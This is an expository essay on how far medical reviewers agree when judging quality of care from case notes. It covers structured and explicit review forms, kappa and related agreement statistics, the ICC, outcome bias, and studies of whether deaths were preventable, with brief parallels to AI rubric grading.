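# Agreement between reviewers of decision quality: free judgement, structured forms and explicit criteria

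## What reviewers are asked to judge and how their agreement is measured

Case-note review is the practice of judging the care a patient received by reading the medical record afterwards. Hospitals use it to learn from deaths, and researchers use it to count adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. Attempts to make such reviews systematic go back to Ernest Codman's work in 1912, and peer review bodies in North America developed much of the present method from the 1970s onwards. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) still call it the gold standard in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline for such research, although hospitals have begun to try computerised surveillance and AI. However, experts who read the same record often disagree about whether the care was good. Medical researchers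 have measured that disagreement for about fifty years. Developers of AI systems now encounter the same disagreement when they have people or other models score an answer against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.

A man with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, but no other illnesses is admitted to hospital for the first time because his breathing has become worse. The doctors take a good history and appropriately give him steroids, antibiotics and nebulised drugs. They order a chest X-ray, but nobody writes down the result. Two days later the notes describe him as improving and the team considers an early discharge, but his blood gases, which show how well the lungs take in oxygen and clear carbon dioxide, are not improving. The team attributes his fast breathing to anxiety. The doctors switch him from nebulisers to inhalers, which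 proves too soon, and the nurses hold back his tablets because they wrongly believe he should take nothing by mouth. He goes into severe type 2 respiratory failure, in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and dies.

The case comes from *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013), in which a single physician reviewed it. Suppose instead that two physicians review it, and neither overlooks anything in the notes. Reviewer A notes that the man got the right drugs from the start and that the respiratory specialists saw him and suggested sensible treatment. People die of COPD even under good care, so A calls the care acceptable and the death unavoidable. Reviewer B notes that the man had no other disease, that his blood gases were a plain warning, and that the team never considered a ventilation mask or intensive care.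 B calls the care unsatisfactory and the death preventable.

### Why reviewers read the record when they already know the result

The man's death does not settle the matter in B's favour. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary (1996), in *Quality of Health Care*, distinguish the process of care (what the staff did) from its outcome (how the patient fared), and argue that assessors should rely much more on process. Mistakes do not always harm the patient, so counting bad outcomes misses most mistakes. In their example, most heart attack patients would survive even if a hospital gave them no treatment, and someone who looked only at survival would think the hospital tolerable. A patient who survived without a clot-dissolving drug they should have had was lucky, but still received poor care. Patients can also do badly after good care, since much of the difference in outcome between patients comes from how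 ill they were to begin with.

Brook, McGlynn and Cleary allow exceptions, including deaths after coronary bypass surgery. These deaths are common enough to compare, they happen soon after the operation, and researchers know how to adjust for the patients' condition. They also reflect things that process measures would miss, such as the surgeon's skill in the operating room. Few medical decisions have outcomes that meet these conditions.

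The same reasoning holds outside medicine. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) uses the example of poker, where the correct play is the one most likely to win, even if that probability is only 51%. A player who follows this rule will play every hand well and still lose many of them. A fair judge therefore uses only what the decision-maker could have known at the time, a standard that *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* states explicitly.

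People find the standard hard to keep. Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, and reviewers of hospital deaths always know that the patient died. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles together with the results, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. The participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the result was no further evidence about the quality of the thinking, and any effect it had on the ratings was bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* is a later replication of one of these experiments. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* tested for the same bias in medical training, using case descriptions in two versions that differed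 only in a final sentence about how the patient did.

A record is also imperfect evidence of what happened. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary give the example of a doctor who may or may not have discussed treatment options with a woman who has just learned that she has breast cancer. She may be too upset to remember the conversation, the doctor may not have written it down, and only a recording would settle it. The unrecorded X-ray in the COPD case leaves a similar gap, because somebody may have looked at the film and seen nothing of note, or nobody may have looked at all. A and B may make different assumptions about which happened without disagreeing about any medical question.

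They may also be answering different questions. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary list several that reviewers are commonly asked, including whether the process of care was adequate, whether better care could have improved the outcome, and whether the quality was acceptable when process and outcome are taken together. A and B could agree that the team should have acted on the blood gases but disagree over whether a ventilator would have saved the man. In studies of preventability, reviewers judge that counterfactual directly. On the British form in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016), they decide whether the death was preventable "on the balance of probability", meaning a chance above 50%. A reviewer who answers no may still think the care was poor.

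### Three forms of review, applied to one case

In implicit review, the expert reads the record and judges it by their own unstated standards, as A and B did in the opening example. *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2010) calls this approach holistic and reports that clinicians like it because it needs no prior assumptions about the case, works for any condition and any aspect of care, and can be quick for an experienced reader. Its weakness is that the standards depend on the reviewer's knowledge and outlook, and other people can't see them. The verdicts "acceptable" and "unsatisfactory" don't show whether A and B noticed different facts or expected different things of a medical team.

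Broder, Oken and colleagues (2002), in *Outpatient Care*, define structured implicit review as review that specifies the key aspects of care to consider and the sources of data to use, but leaves the verdict on quality to the individual reviewer. The American research institute RAND did much of the early work. It devised forms for particular diseases in a study of Medicare, and Rubin, Kahn and colleagues (1990), in *Guidelines for Structured Implicit Review of the Quality of Hospital Care*, then adapted them to medical and surgical conditions of all kinds.

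The physician reviewed the COPD case using a form of this type, which required a comment and a score from 1 to 6 for each of three phases of care (admission, initial management and later management) and for care overall. A 6 means excellent care that met current best practice, and a 5 or 4 means lapses in minor areas only. A 3 means care fell short in one significant area and a 2 in more than one, in both cases without the potential to harm the patient. A 1 means a significant lapse that harmed the patient or could have.

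The reviewer gave the man's admission a 4, his initial management a 4, his later management a 2 and his care overall a 3. The same reviewer also wrote that earlier referral to intensive care and an aminophylline infusion "may have changed outcome". Read literally, the scale puts a lapse that may have led to the patient's death under 1. A second physician who shared all of these opinions but applied the definitions strictly could give a 1 where the first gave a 3. The form directs both reviewers to the same parts of the record, and a third person can see from the comments where their reasoning diverges, but the form does not make the reviewers equally strict.

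The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), a professional body for doctors in the UK, uses this method and calls it structured judgement review. According to the RCP's *Project information*, the method's principle is that trained clinicians comment on the care in explicit statements, so that others can reproduce the judgement.

Explicit criteria are items written before the review that the reviewer marks as met or not met. In their 2010 comparison, Hutchinson and colleagues used a list of 37 questions for COPD. Many only describe the patient, but others concern the care, such as whether the patient received antibiotics, nebulised bronchodilators and systemic corticosteroids, whether staff took a chest X-ray, and whether the X-ray report is in the notes. If the patient's blood pH fell below 7.35 at any time, meaning that the blood had become too acidic, the reviewer records whether the patient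 received ventilatory support. If not, the reviewer records whether the notes contain a reason, for example that the patient refused or that the support was not appropriate, so that a justified omission does not count as a failure.

The man's pH was normal on admission. If it dropped below 7.35 when his breathing failed, as it usually does in acute failure of this type, his care meets the items on antibiotics, bronchodilators, steroids and taking an X-ray, and fails those on the X-ray report and ventilation. If these six items count equally, his care scores four out of six, or 67%. A and B would very probably both reach that figure, as would a trained nurse or records technician, because none of the items requires an opinion on whether the care was good.

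The physician who read the whole record was troubled by fast breathing that doctors mistook for anxiety, a premature switch to inhalers and tablets that nurses withheld in error, but the list has no item for any of these. Using a list also still requires judgement, at the earlier stage when somebody decides what belongs on it. Hutchinson and colleagues used a questionnaire for this, on which each item could be rated essential, desirable or non-essential. An AI rubric is the same kind of list, usually with weights attached.

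### Kappa, and why it depends on how common the finding is

Whichever form the reviewers use, their agreement has to be measured. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent reviewers of the same cases give the same ratings. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* explains that when it is high, the assessment does not depend on any specific reviewer.

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two reviewers give the same answer. Suppose two reviewers read the records of the same 100 deaths. Each calls 5 of the deaths preventable, including 2 that the other also calls preventable.

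| | B: preventable | B: not preventable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: preventable | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A: not preventable | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 92 = 94 deaths, so raw agreement is 94%. That looks excellent until one asks what they would have achieved without reading anything. Had each drawn five names from a hat, they would still have agreed on about 90 deaths, nearly all of them "not preventable". Cohen's kappa takes this chance agreement out. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give the formula as

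kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed proportion of agreement and Pe the proportion that chance alone would produce. The chance that both say "preventable" is 0.05 × 0.05, and the chance that both say "not preventable" is 0.95 × 0.95. Together these make Pe = 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values mean that the reviewers agree less often than chance would have them do.

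Suppose A and B review 100 other deaths. Each calls 50 preventable, and 47 are on both lists. They again disagree on six deaths, so raw agreement is still 94%. But chance agreement is now only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88. Kappa is higher because the six disagreements now take away 6 of the 50 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, compared with 6 of only 9.5 when preventable deaths were rare.

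Kappa can change with how common a finding is, even when the reviewers are equally accurate. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 95% of the truly preventable deaths and correctly clear 95% of the others, making their mistakes independently. If half of all deaths are preventable, their kappa is 0.81. If only 5% are, it is 0.45. Kappas from studies in which the finding was rare therefore cannot be compared with kappas from studies in which it was common as if they measured the reviewers alone. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* points out that versions of kappa for more than two reviewers have the same property.

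Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 2Po − 1, so it depends only on raw agreement. Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of cases that the two reviewers call preventable. The table below adds a harder test case of 100 deaths, in which each reviewer again calls 5 deaths preventable but they never pick the same one. Shankar and Bangdiwala use this example with neutral labels.

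| 100 deaths | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer picks 5, with 2 in common | 94% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Each reviewer picks 50, with 47 in common | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Each reviewer picks 5, with none in common | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Shankar and Bangdiwala treat the low kappas as a paradox to be resolved, and they recommend Bangdiwala's own B-statistic, which stays close to raw agreement in lopsided tables like these. Whether there is a paradox depends on what the figure is for. The adjusted figures are reasonable for predicting how often two reviewers will put the same label on a death. For a hospital deciding which deaths to investigate, kappa seems more informative, because AC1 is 0.89 in the last row even though the two reviewers never agreed that a death was preventable.

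Reporting agreement on each answer separately also helps, a remedy that Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to Cicchetti and Feinstein. In the first set of deaths, A and B made ten "preventable" judgements between them. Four of these were for deaths that both reviewers judged preventable, so agreement on "preventable" is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Agreement on "not preventable" is 184 out of 190, or 0.97. Computer scientists call each of these figures an F1 score, and their average is the macro-F1 common in research on AI graders. Few studies give several figures, but *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2019) reports kappa, PABAK and the indices of prevalence and bias together.

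Kappa can also be higher when reviewers differ in severity, a reviewer's constant tendency to rate more harshly or leniently than others. Suppose there are two pairs of reviewers, and each pair agrees on 60 of 100 cases. In the first pair, both reviewers say yes to 60 cases, and kappa is 0.17. In the second, one reviewer says yes to 60 and the other to only 30, and kappa is 0.26. Kappa is higher for the second pair because the difference in severity lowers the agreement expected by chance. A reader who sees kappa without the underlying table may miss this difference.

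### The intraclass correlation and the value of more reviews

Kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts. For ratings on a scale, such as a score from 0 to 100 for how preventable a death was, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It starts from the fact that ratings of different cases by different reviewers vary, and divides that variation by source:

ICC = case variance / (case variance + reviewer variance + residual variance)

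Case variance reflects real differences between the cases, as the average reviewer would see them. Reviewer variance comes from differences in reviewers' general severity. The residual is everything else. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues explain that it combines a reviewer's inconsistency in rating the same record on different days with reviewer-by-case interaction, in which a reviewer rates a particular case higher or lower than their general severity would predict. Separating the two requires a study in which reviewers read some records twice.

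Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the case variance is 100, the reviewer variance is 40 and the residual variance is 260. The ICC is then 100 / 400 = 0.25, so a quarter of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between cases. The standard deviation is 10 points for the true differences between cases and about 17 for the noise in a single rating. If reviewer B rates one death 45 and reviewer A rates another 30, that is weak evidence that the first death was more preventable.

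Some researchers leave the reviewer variance out of the ICC's denominator. This is defensible if the same reviewers read every case and only the ranking matters, because a harsh reviewer then lowers all the scores alike. Leaving it out would raise the ICC in the example from 0.25 to 0.28. If each case goes to whichever reviewer is free, differences in severity add noise to the scores, so the reviewer variance has to stay in the denominator.

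Like kappa, the ICC depends on both the reviewers and the cases. If the same reviewers, with the same noise of 300, rated records in which care ranged from excellent to very poor and the case variance was 300, their ICC would double to 0.5 without any improvement in their judgement. Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling Quality of Care*, examined whether ratings are more reliable for diseases with a better-developed evidence base. Anyone making such a comparison has to check whether a higher ICC comes from less noise or only from greater differences between cases. The ICC and kappa are closely related. If "preventable" is scored as 1 and "not preventable" as 0 in the first set of 100 deaths, the correlation between A's and B's answers is 0.37, the same as their kappa.

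One noisy reading can be improved by adding others. The average of several independent reviews keeps all of the case variance and divides the noise by the number of reviews. The Spearman-Brown formula expresses this in terms of reliability:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a single review, k the number of reviews and R the reliability of their average. With r = 0.25 and k = 12, R is 12 × 0.25 / (1 + 11 × 0.25) = 3 / 3.75 = 0.8. The variances give the same answer, since averaging 12 reviews cuts the noise variance from 300 to 25, and 100 / (100 + 25) is 0.8. R rises slowly, reaching 0.5 with three reviews and 0.8 only after nine more. The formula assumes that the reviews are independent. If B reads A's comments first, B's review adds less reliability than the formula predicts.

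### How much reliability is enough

Authors often translate these coefficients into words. The most common scheme comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The cut-off points are conventions with no theory behind them. By this scheme, agreement between A and B is "fair" on the first set of deaths and "almost perfect" on the second, although they disagree six times in each. The labels also do not transfer to other measures. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1, which is not comparable with kappa. Authors also use the words inconsistently. In their 2010 report, for example, Hutchinson and colleagues describe an ICC of 0.45 as "modest" and one of 0.46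 as "moderate".

A better guide is how the ratings will be used. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues take 0.8 as the target for a decision about an individual death. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, reaching that target takes twelve reviews of the same record, as the Spearman-Brown example shows. No hospital will do that routinely. But if a hospital wants an average for all its deaths, it can average over cases as well as reviews. In the invented example, each rating is mostly noise, but 100 deaths, each reviewed once by a different reviewer, give a mean with a standard error of about 2 points.

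Averaging across records reduces the effect of a reviewer's severity only if the reviewers vary. If one physician reads all 100 records, that physician's severity affects the average in full, and the standard error rises to between 6 and 7 points. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues conclude that a programme for comparing hospitals has to distribute records among reviewers more or less at random, and so cannot have each hospital's own staff review its deaths.

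Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If A and B both mark the COPD team down because they know that the man died, they will agree, and adding ten more reviewers with the same bias will make the average rating more reliable but no fairer to the team. A rating is valid if it measures what it should. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity, and agreement with another rater reliability. Good care has no gold standard, so researchers have to assess validity indirectly. *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, which tested a form for children's emergency care, compared the form's scores with medication errors and also checked whether two physicians agreed.

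## Overall judgements of care, with and without a guiding form

Physicians who judge the overall quality of care from the same record agree somewhat more often than they would by chance. Goldman's 1992 meta-analysis of peer assessments found a mean weighted kappa of 0.31, which *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites as background to its own results. Weighted kappa is used for ordered scales and counts a near miss, such as a 4 against a 5, as partial agreement. If the scale had only two points and two reviewers each rated care as poor in 20 of 100 records, a kappa of 0.31 would mean that they both gave that rating to about 9 of the same records, compared with 4 expected by chance.

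In 2007, Lilford and colleagues published a systematic review restricted to 26 papers in which two or three raters independently judged the quality of care. Some papers reported more than one measurement, so there were 66 comparisons. The mean kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.70, and the lowest was almost the same as Goldman's figure.

Part of the spread came from the method, since reviews with explicit criteria had higher kappas than implicit ones, and part came from what reviewers were asked to look for. They agreed better on outcomes, including adverse effects of treatment, than on errors in the process of care. This is not very surprising, because a record usually makes it plain that a patient got worse, whereas saying that the doctor should have done something else requires an opinion. But judging a decision fairly means assessing the process, so the higher agreement figures mostly come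 from an easier and less relevant task.

Lilford and colleagues also found that kappa was associated with how common poor care was in the records. For the equally accurate reviewers in the earlier example, prevalence alone changed kappa by 0.36, almost the width of the whole range in the review. Some of the differences between types of review may therefore be due to prevalence rather than the reviewers. Lilford and colleagues suggest considering tetrachoric and polychoric correlations instead. These assume that each reviewer forms a continuous impression of how bad the care was and converts it into a category at some cut-off, and they estimate how closely two reviewers' impressions correlate. This correlation need not fall when poor care becomes rarer. However, the method assumes a particular distribution for the impressions, and a two-by-two table holds too little information to check that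 assumption.

Even the low figures may overstate agreement between reviewers. Lilford and colleagues warn of publication bias. This could arise because researchers often measure reliability when introducing a new instrument. If their reviewers barely agree, they have good reason to revise the form or abandon the paper before anyone else sees the result.

### What a structured form makes the reviewer do

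*Structured implicit review for physician implicit measurement of quality of care* (Kahn, 1989) sets out RAND's early form and the guidelines for its use, and was prepared for the federal agency that then ran Medicare. Rubenstein, Kahn and colleagues (1990) studied whether care had changed after Medicare altered how it paid hospitals. Reviewers used a structured implicit form to assess the records of 1,366 Medicare patients hospitalised with heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a stroke or a hip fracture. They rated care as poor or very poor for 25% of the patients from 1981–82 and 12% of those from 1985–86. Noisy ratings are good enough for comparing averages in this way.

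In the same study, 30% of the patients whose care the reviewers rated very poor died within 30 days of admission, compared with 17% of those whose care they rated very good. A valid measure of care would produce that gap, but so would outcome bias if the reviewers could see from the record who had died.

The steps are easiest to follow in a short descendant of the RAND forms, the scale for children's emergency care in *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*. The reviewer first rates how well the physician gathered information about the acute problem, then how the physician put the information together and arrived at diagnoses, then the initial treatment plan and orders, then the plan to discharge, admit or transfer the child and arrange follow-up, and finally the quality of care as a whole. Each rating is on a seven-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely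 appropriate", and the five ratings add up to a total between 5 and 35.

On a form like this, the care of the man with COPD in the opening example would lose marks in several places. The missing X-ray result would count under gathering information, the doctors' attribution of his fast breathing to anxiety under diagnosis, and the early switch to inhalers under treatment. A reviewer who would otherwise have remembered only the respiratory failure at the end has to consider each of these before giving an overall rating. The reviewer still decides how much each should lower that rating.

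*An Implicit Review Method for Measuring the Quality of In-hospital Nursing Care* (Pearson, Chang and colleagues, 1997) describes how the team developed such a form for the nursing care of elderly patients with heart failure. They adopted a conceptual framework for nursing quality, had nursing experts review their work, wrote an instruction manual for the form, and then selected and trained the reviewers. RAND also intended its general form of 1990 for use with a training session. Rubin and colleagues explain that reviewers could keep the guidelines for reference afterwards.

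Ratings alone are useful for monitoring thousands of patients, but ward staff who want to learn from one death can't tell from them why the reviewer thought the care was poor. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore included written comments on their form to give the reasons. They trained reviewers to state judgements outright, as in "pitiful dose" of a diuretic, rather than imply them, as in "no blood gases".

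Hospitals in England now use a version of this method, the Structured Judgement Review, to examine deaths. The guide for reviewers is *Using the structured judgement review method* (2016), from the National Mortality Case Record Review Programme, which covers adults who died in acute hospitals in England and Scotland. One person usually carries out the review. On Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's form for senior doctors and nurses, the *Mortality Structured Judgement Review (SJR) Proforma*, the reviewer first gives the admission diagnosis, then says whether the patient was expected to die, either at admission or later, briefly summarises the case and enters the cause of death. The answer about expected death may influence the rest of the review, since a reviewer who has just ticked "yes" may look less hard for mistakes.

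The reviewer then comments on each phase of care, from admission to the end of life, and scores it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Overall care also gets a comment and a score. According to Ede, Pickworth and colleagues (2025), in *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients*, the original form also has a list of types of problem, such as a problem in assessment, investigation or diagnosis, and a score for how avoidable the death was. They quote the method's definition of the standard as current good practice, "for example, your professional standards or your professional perspective", which two reviewers can follow faithfully and still apply different standards.

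### Agreement between reviewers who have a form

*Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) tested structured implicit review on the records of 313 frail older adults at eight sites of an American managed care programme. Two reviewers read each of 180 records, and one reviewer read each of the other 133. The pairs, assigned at random, were two geriatricians, two geriatric nurse practitioners or one of each. Reviewers judged process and outcome separately, both for care overall and for eight "tracer" conditions such as arthritis. Reliability was above 0.40 for five of the outcome measures and none of the process measures.

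The process ratings were weak for several reasons. Reviewers could not distinguish well between one patient's management and another's, so little of the variance in ratings came from differences between cases. Individual reviewers were also consistently harsh or lenient, and physicians as a group rated differently from nurse practitioners. Programme organisers who know their reviewers can correct for individual or professional differences in severity, but not for reviewers' inability to tell cases apart.

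*Peer review of the quality of care* proposes, among other remedies, a greater emphasis on measuring outcomes. That would raise agreement, but only by assessing something other than the quality of decisions.

Hofer and colleagues developed a form for judging a year of care, which 12 reviewers used in 496 reviews of 70 patient records from 26 clinical sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The evidence base for treatment was strong for diabetes and high blood pressure but weaker for the other conditions, COPD and a mixed group of acute illnesses. The ICC of a single review was 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, and between 0.16 and 0.26 for the rest. The lower figures were comparable to most earlier published estimates for structured implicit review of hospital care.

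By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require 5 reviews per record if a single review has a reliability of 0.46, 12 if it is 0.26, and 21 if it is 0.16.

Hofer and colleagues attribute the higher ICC for diabetes to variance between cases, because the reviewers collectively saw care that ranged from poor to good, and not to more careful or more uniform reviewing. Their breakdown of the variance complicates this explanation a little, since differences in reviewer severity were relatively large for COPD and the acute illnesses, and noise was large for the acute illnesses. The main finding could mean that good evidence gives physicians a shared basis for calling some care bad, and that without it they rate most patients' care about the same. But the ratings alone can't rule out the possibility that the care of diabetes and high blood pressure varied more at these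 sites.

*Measuring Quality of Care*, a preliminary report on the project by Hofer, Asch and colleagues, put the reliability for diabetes and high blood pressure at 0.45, based on 180 reviews. It calculated that removing the reviewers' constant tendencies to be harsh or lenient could raise this to as much as 0.53. By these figures, about 45% of the variance came from the cases, 15% from reviewer severity and 40% from everything else, so even a perfect correction for severity would leave most of the disagreement. The preliminary figure for acute illnesses was 0.11, lower than anything in the final analysis, which gives some idea of how uncertain estimates from 60 or 70 records are.

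The children's emergency form produced a similar figure to the one for diabetes. Two specialists in paediatric emergency medicine each read the records of 178 children, with no training on sample cases. The ICC of the total score was 0.65 for the mean of their two readings and 0.48 for a single reading. However, this type of ICC leaves out differences in reviewer severity, and the two reviewers differed considerably. One rated the plan for discharge and follow-up "extremely appropriate" for 10 children, and the other did so for 64.

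Agreement in the same data is much lower when measured by kappa. *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* also reports that, on the overall question, the two physicians agreed on whether care was acceptable or unacceptable for 75% of the children. One physician found the care acceptable for 76% of them and the other for 79%, so they would have agreed on about 65% by chance. Kappa is therefore about 0.29, close to Goldman's mean of 0.31. The apparent improvement from Goldman's mean to the form's ICC of 0.48 comes largely from the choice of statistic.

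A much more detailed form did not do better in a related field. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* describes a manual that researchers developed so that German pension insurers could check physicians' reports on people claiming a disability pension. It has 22 items, most with written definitions of each grade, and an overall criterion for whether the report's reasoning is coherent. Nineteen trained physicians used it on 20 reports. On the overall criterion, their Kendall's W, a measure of concordance from 0 to 1, was 0.39, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.36 between any two of them.

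### The reliability of the Structured Judgement Review

Hospitals use the Structured Judgement Review widely, but very little has been published on its reliability. The best available figure for its immediate predecessor comes from developmental work by Hutchinson and colleagues. When two or three physicians separately reviewed the same case notes, the intraclass correlation (ICC) of their scores was 0.52. Hospitals usually review each death once, but at that level of agreement they would need four reviews per death to reach a reliability of 0.8.

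The larger study that followed could not test agreement between reviewers, because no two of them reviewed the same record. Forty physicians, each working in their own hospital, reviewed 1,566 records from 20 English hospitals. Hutchinson and colleagues instead examined whether the scores fitted the comments for 119 patients who had died, and found that they did. Reviewers who gave an overall score of 1 had written nearly four negative comments for every positive one, while those who gave a 6 had written 21 positive comments for every negative one. This is good evidence that each reviewer's scores and comments were consistent, but different reviewers might still have disagreed about the same record.

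Scores may also not fully match the reviewer's comments. The man with COPD was given a 3, but Hutchinson and colleagues remark that the comments could support a 2, and a literal reading of the scale gave a 1. All three scores are below the line for satisfactory care, so a hospital that only wants to pick out deaths for further discussion would still pick out this one. A hospital that investigates only deaths scored 1 would miss it.

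Of the 117 deaths with an overall score, 96 received a 4 or higher, and the standard deviation was about 1.2 points. If the earlier ICC of 0.52 held for these deaths, two physicians who read the same record would differ by about one point on average, enough to move a case from a 4 to a 3, across the threshold for satisfactory care.

A more recent study reports much better agreement. Ede and colleagues adapted the Structured Judgement Review to assess the care of 390 ward patients in England whose vital signs had become dangerously abnormal. Two researchers trained in the method did the reviews, and their weighted kappa was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.89). The patients who died had a median score of 4 and the survivors a median of 3, so knowing the outcome did not simply lower the reviewers' scores.

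Hospital reviewers in general are unlikely to reach 0.74. The two researchers worked on the same project and met regularly to discuss the data. Their scores also drew on measures they had defined in advance, such as whether staff checked the patient's vital signs within an hour, so the method partly relied on explicit criteria. A physician who reviews a few deaths a year in another hospital has no such meetings or measures.

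A study of weekend and weekday emergency admissions in England tested agreement under more ordinary conditions. Its protocol, *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, randomly assigned 4,000 records from 20 hospital trusts among 80 reviewers, with 800 records going to two reviewers each. The reviewers wrote short narrative judgements and rated overall care on a five-point scale, much as in a Structured Judgement Review. Te (2021), in *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement*, analysed ratings from this project and describes disagreement between clinicians reviewing the same case as moderate to high. Te found no significant effect of selected reviewer attitudes on the ratings. A significant proportion of the variation remained unexplained after Te also considered the reviewers' demographics and the characteristics of the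 cases.

### What the form itself contributes

Researchers differ on the value of structure, but their positions are compatible, since a form could improve agreement between reviewers and still leave it inadequate. *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* cites earlier work as showing that structured review is more reliable than unstructured review, and Hutchinson and colleagues hold that structure limits the variability between reviewers. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, however, states that studies have scarcely confirmed the expectation of adequate to good reliability.

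| Study of reviewers with a form | Who reviewed what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Peer review of the quality of care* | Pairs of geriatricians or nurse practitioners, 180 records | Above 0.40 for five outcome measures and for no process measure |
| Hofer and colleagues | 12 reviewers, 70 records | ICC 0.46 with strong evidence for treatment, 0.16–0.26 with weaker evidence |
| *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* | 2 physicians, 178 records | ICC 0.48 for one reading |
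| Hutchinson and colleagues, developmental work | 2 or 3 physicians per record | ICC 0.52 |
| *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* | 19 physicians, 20 expert reports | Kendall's W 0.39 |
| Ede and colleagues | 2 researchers on a study of 390 patients | Weighted kappa 0.74 |

The table gives fairly firm evidence that, leaving aside the two researchers who worked closely together, a single overall judgement made with a form falls well short of the 0.8 needed for a verdict on an individual case. It can't show how much worse the same reviewers would have done without a form, because all of them had one. The pooled figures can't show this either, because Goldman's mean comes from other records and other reviewers, and Lilford and colleagues compare implicit review with explicit criteria.

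Few studies have had physicians judge the same cases with and without a form, although the experiment would not be difficult. A hospital could draw 100 records, randomly assign half of its reviewers to use a form, and ask all of them the same overall question at the end, on the same scale. Each record would need at least two readings in each group. The researchers should then compare the reviewer and residual variances as well as the ICCs, in case the form changes how far apart the reviewers place the cases, which would affect the ICC.

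My own expectation would be a modest gain, if Hofer and colleagues are right about where low reliability comes from.

At a reliability of 0.16, the noise variance is more than five times the case variance. If the case variance did not increase, a form would have to remove over three quarters of the noise variance to raise reliability to 0.46.

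## Judging whether a death could have been prevented

Finding that some of a hospital's care was poor does not show how many patients died because of it. A reviewer has to judge whether each patient who died would have survived with better care. Nobody can check that judgement, because the patients never received the better care.

### Imagining better care

Hogan's (2014) *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality Study 2 (PRISM) Medical Record Review Manual* sets out how doctors in a large study of English hospital deaths should judge whether a death was avoidable. The reviewer reads the record of the admission in chronological order, trying to see events as the clinical team did, and leaves any post-mortem report until last. The reviewer then compares the care the patient received with the care they should have received, looking for points where it fell below an acceptable standard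 and caused harm. The reviewer considers whether the death was avoidable only after finding such a point. If a patient dies from bleeding into the brain after appropriate treatment with a clot-dissolving drug, the bleed is a complication and the death does not count as avoidable.

Reviewers answer on a six-point scale, on which 4 means "probably avoidable, more than 50-50". Hogan's example of high avoidability is a 74-year-old man whose haemoglobin fell for ten days after an operation on a leg artery. Nobody found where he was bleeding, and the post-mortem showed an ulcer. He was known to take aspirin, the ward had given him two more drugs that hinder clotting, and nobody had followed up a low haemoglobin result from two months earlier. In the example of medium avoidability, an 80-year-old with a broken hip waited 17 days for surgery. Staff stopped a drug against blood clots during the wait,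 and the patient died a day after the operation, presumably of a clot in the lung. The delay is easy to criticise, but some patients get clots even with prompt surgery and the right drugs.

The man with COPD in the opening example poses the same difficulty. Suppose reviewer A thinks a ventilation mask would have had a 70% chance of correcting the man's blood gases, and that he would then have had a 70% chance of surviving, so the chance of preventing the death was 49%. Reviewer B puts each step at 75%, which makes 56%. They hardly disagree about the medicine, but on a form with a 50% threshold, only B would record the death as preventable.

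Reviewers also need to know what standard to compare the care with. Hogan asks them to use an acceptable standard, whereas some American forms ask about optimal care, which would save more patients. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) judged each harm twice, by what doctors could have done in the community and by what the prison could have done given its rules and resources. Of 233 harms among higher-risk prisoners, 151 were at least probably avoidable by the community standard but only 81 by the prison standard.

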